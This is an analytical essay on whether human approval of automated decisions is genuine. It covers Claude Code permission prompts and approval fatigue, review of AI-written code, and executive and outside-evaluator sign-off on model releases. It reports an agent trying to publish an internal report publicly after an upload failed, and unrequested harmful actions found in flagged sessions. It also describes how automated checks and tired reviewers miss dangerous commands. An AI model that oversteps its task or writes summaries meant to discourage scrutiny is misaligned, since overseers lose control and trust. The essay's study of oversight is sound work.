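If an organisation has to prove that its reviews are real, it no longer benefits from keeping poor records, as Uber found in Amsterdam. Unshell would have placed a similar burden of proof on companies without the listed signs of substance.

But this also creates demand for evidence written after the fact, such as business plans and review policies. Records made during the work deserve more weight, especially those the software creates automatically. Even genuine evidence takes time and money to examine. The trial in *Otay* took eight days, and the opinion was entry 349 on the court's docket, according to Federal Tax Procedure. A large company can afford such a defence more easily than a small one with equally good reviewers.

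Unannounced tests are harder to prepare for. When organisations know what a test looks like, they can behave well during the test and badly the rest of the time. Volkswagen did this with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. In 2015, US regulators said some of its cars emitted, on the road, up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

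Seeded errors in the recruiter's ordinary queue would avoid this problem if neither she nor her manager knew which applications were false. The employer should not choose them alone, since it could pick obvious mistakes or warn its staff. A regulator or independent tester could supply the files and vary them, because reviewers will eventually recognise repeated ones. The tests take time, but their main drawback is the damage to trust. Staff may reasonably resent secret tests if their employer punishes them for missing errors they had no time to find under the targets it set.

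### Vague standards or bright lines

Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether a broad standard, such as "meaningful review", works better than a bright-line rule, such as "at least five minutes per case". In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow argued that rules take more work to write but less to apply, because officials work out the details once, in advance. Rules therefore make most sense for situations that occur often, such as human review with 400 decisions in a single shift.

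David Weisbach argued for standards in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Simple rules handle common transactions well but give wrong results in unusual ones. Taxpayers seek out those unusual transactions and copy them until they are common. Lawmakers can respond by adding more and more exceptions, or they can keep the rules simple and use a broad standard against abuse. Chirelstein and Zelenak, in *Tax Shelters and the Search for a Silver Bullet* (2005), thought such standards had failed to stop tax shelters. They proposed a flat rule against deducting losses that the taxpayer had not really suffered, whatever the motive.

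Project Soy supports Weisbach's argument. The Treasury issued a regulation to close the gap that Liberty Global had exploited, but a district court held it invalid because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation. The case was then decided under the broad standard. Judge Eid objected that Congress writes specific tax rules to give taxpayers certainty. Her objection is serious for a company doing ordinary business but weaker for Liberty Global, whose executives knew before they finalised the plan that a regulation could still apply retroactively.

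Detailed rules don't always produce more consistent decisions. John and Valerie Braithwaite (1995) found that nursing home inspectors were more consistent in Australia, which had 31 broad standards, than in the United States, which had more than 500 federal rules. No inspector could keep hundreds of rules in mind, so the Americans checked different ones. The Australians had time to discuss what they saw with staff, residents and one another.

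For human review, a bright-line rule works best as a minimum. An employer that doesn't store the AI's original recommendation, or whose reviewers never open the applications they reject, should fail without a long inquiry into motives. Passing should not be enough to show that the reviews are real, because an employer can meet a known minimum without improving them. The broad standard would then apply to employers that follow every rule but whose reviews change nothing.

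That leaves a conscientious employer unsure whether it has done enough. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by presuming that reviews are meaningful if reviewers catch a published share of errors in unannounced tests. An employer can plan for such a target, and it is harder to fake than an open screen or a paragraph of reasons, because someone has to find the errors. The tests would not suit decisions on which experts disagree, or small offices with too few cases to test. In those situations, employers would still have to rely on a regulator's judgement of how they work.

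## Can AI companies test their own human approvals this way?

AI companies can test their own approvals, but the right test depends on how many there are. A programmer using an AI agent may approve hundreds of commands in a day, so a company can plant dangerous ones and count how many the programmer catches. An AI company releases only a few major models a year, too few to calculate a meaningful catch rate. But a slow inquiry like the one in *Development Securities*, which spent ten days on a few board meetings, would be practical for so few decisions. Code review falls between these two cases.

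### Permission prompts for AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber quotes an early Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026.

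Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate proves little. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had a rule approving some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules covered everything written in a common programming language, which is nearly the same as approving any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, so the users in those sessions weren't giving even nominal sign-off.

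Anthropic also ran an experiment with planted errors. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which the software would not really run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automated check. Its published totals imply these results:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
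|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the check alone, so adding human approval would have changed the result in about 0.6% of cases. The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

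Pressing "no" at a prompt stops the command, so the prompt isn't a sham by design. But a user who has already clicked through 50 prompts gives very little protection.

The experiment probably makes users look somewhat worse than they are, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. The published results also omit how many safe commands the automated check blocked, and a check that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, since customers get more work out of an agent that runs for hours without stopping.

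Its data from real use points the same way but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen between the two modes themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

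### Fewer approvals at better moments

In August, Anthropic began making the automated check the default. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. One argument for this change is that a person who makes five well-timed decisions oversees an agent better than one who clicks through 200 prompts.

Some evidence supports that argument. Users reject only 3% of individual commands, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, which a user can often judge more easily than a line of code. Anthropic also reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about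 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening.

These rates have the same weakness as an override rate. A user may reject a plan because she prefers a different layout for her website, so a rejection doesn't show that she would notice a dangerous step.

The plan a person approves may not include the dangerous step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A reviewer would have had no reason to object to the original plan. The automated check blocked the publication and asked the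 user what to do.

That interruption was well timed, and the user's answer could change what happened. But the interruption depended on the check flagging the problem. In the experiment, the check allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and under the new default no person would normally see those before they ran. Fewer approvals can make each remaining approval more meaningful while leaving more actions without any human approval. A company that works this way should say that software reviews most actions and a person handles the exceptions. If the agent were rejecting job applicants, this arrangement would not meet a law that requires a person to consider each case.

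Another difficulty, according to Mitchell and colleagues, is that "oversight degrades the overseer". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983. Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence comes from other kinds of automation, early studies or users' own accounts, so the size of the effect for AI agents is still uncertain.

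Bad approvals could also make later AI systems harder to oversee. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. A developer could limit this by independently checking a sample of approvals before training on them.

Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would change when an agent asks for approval. It could finish a logical unit of work before presenting all the changes together, and stop for explicit verification before actions with serious consequences. Other remedies would help reviewers stay skilled and alert. Employers could have staff regularly do the work without AI, limit long sessions with breaks and shifts, and drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They could also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them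 a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance.

Nobody has published a test of whether users are more careful when prompts are rare and usually serious, though research on rare targets suggests that they would be. Anthropic could test this by repeating its experiment with the automated check switched on, so that testers saw only the few commands the check referred to them. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

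### Human review of AI-written code

When an agent works for hours without approvals, the human decision often comes at the end. Developers usually submit code changes as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before the changes enter the product. Engineers at Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, for example, receive finished pull requests from agents. Anthropic says that at business customers that adopted the automated check, the people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists pull-request reviews among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models, so a careless review at Anthropic could matter beyond a single product.

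When teams produce more code, they have more to review. The software analytics company Faros AI reported in 2025 that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests than other teams, while review time rose by 91% and bugs per developer by 9%. Coding agents have changed a great deal since then, and the comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the difference. Longer review time also doesn't necessarily mean more careful review, because a change can wait in a queue for two days and then be reviewed in two minutes.

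Reviewers also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its automated tests. In the programming experiment described earlier, participants missed most of the "silent" faults that had passed such tests.

Some companies may respond by requiring sign-off from more senior staff. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that, after a series of outages, Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon disputed parts of the account and said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code.

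A senior engineer needs enough time to review changes, even though she may know about connections between systems that a junior colleague has never seen. If six junior engineers each submit five changes a day, and each change takes 20 minutes to review properly, she would need ten hours a day for reviews alone. Unless the company reduced the number of changes or released her from other work, she would be approving changes she didn't have time to review properly.

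Human reviews of an AI agent's code are much easier to test than reviews of AI hiring decisions. Software teams already store every version, so a company can compare the code the agent submitted with the code that went live and see what the reviewer changed. When something breaks later, engineers can often trace the failure to a particular change and find out who approved it. The company will never find every fault this way, since some do no visible harm for years, but it will learn far more than an employer can about applicants it rejected. It can also test reviewers by planting faults in a copy of the product that never reaches customers.

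### Sign-off on risk reports and releases

Unlike the recruiter, the executives who approve a new model have the authority to refuse and can usually make time to read the evidence, but they often own shares in a company that gains from the release. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should be responsible for giving it. Similarly, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Applied to internal approvals, that rule would disqualify most executives at most AI companies.

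That makes it important to ask whether the approver could have refused to sign off. A past refusal or delay is the most obvious evidence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of costly safety decisions by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including the delay of the company's Mythos model. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day it found signs that models in them might have reached the internet.

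These decisions show that people inside the companies can stop things. They are weaker evidence of genuine oversight of any particular release, because halting a test costs far less than cancelling a product, and a company can also delay a release for commercial reasons. A company that has never refused a release may still have genuine oversight. The tax courts never required a board to have refused anything, and a company whose models have all been safe enough would have had no reason to refuse one.

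It would be more useful to know in advance what finding would lead the executives to refuse. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to commit the company to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. According to Mowshowitz, critics object that the third version dropped this commitment, and Amodei replies that the company needs flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable when the science is changing quickly, but if no result in a risk report obliges anyone to act, an outsider can't tell from the report whether it influenced the decision.

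A company could also use dissent as evidence, by recording who objected to a release, what they had read and how the executives answered them. Notes made at the time would be better evidence than formulaic minutes like the Jersey directors'. The company should also record what happens to the people who object, since staff who expect to suffer for objecting will keep quiet.

The order of events also matters, as it did in *Laerstate*. An investigator could check whether a company had promised customers a launch date before it finished its safety tests, or whether executives received a 200-page risk report an hour before they approved it. The investigator should also ask when staff began using the model, because some of the risk starts then.

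Planted errors could help a little. A company could give its reviewers an old risk report with a known flaw in the argument and see who finds it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is one such report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR later published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. The outside review led to a better document, but that doesn't show it changed any decision about a model.

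### What outside examiners can publish

An outside examiner can tell the public whether good evidence supported an internal sign-off, but only as far as the company lets the examiner see and publish that evidence.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders can publish | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's report on misalignment | Their own conclusions, if Anthropic didn't veto them | Anything, though Anthropic made no redactions |
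| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Risk assessments, and their opinion of any redactions | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance, with no veto |
| METR's November 2026 assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic | Their main conclusions, and whether these relied on redacted evidence | Any non-public information |
| OpenAI's agreements with four embedded assessors, announced in November 2026 | Independent findings within an agreed scope | Confidential information, and OpenAI can ask for a delay |

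The October review had the weakest formal terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", a statement Anthropic had the power to block but didn't.

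The company then gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But greater access doesn't mean that the public learns more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is plausible, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

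Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to refuse the audit. Comparing METR to bank examiners overstates its independence, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

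The complaint about independence is harder to reconcile with what METR has published. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released on the same day as its November assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR would hardly have written that if it only wanted to please Anthropic. But METR has no power to stop a release, and this review appeared nearly four months after the date it covered, so its work is better as evidence about the quality of Anthropic's sign-offs than as a safeguard on each one.

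Outsiders also have little to check against, because, as Cotra points out, AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone else could verify or disprove. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. An evaluator whose income depends on the company has a reason to be lenient, as a tax adviser does when writing an opinion for a client.

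From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers of frontier AI to have an independent audit every year, so a company will no longer be able to end outside scrutiny just by ending a partnership. An annual audit will often come too late to affect a particular release, but the auditor can still establish what the executives knew when they signed, provided the company has kept dated copies of the evidence and of any objections.
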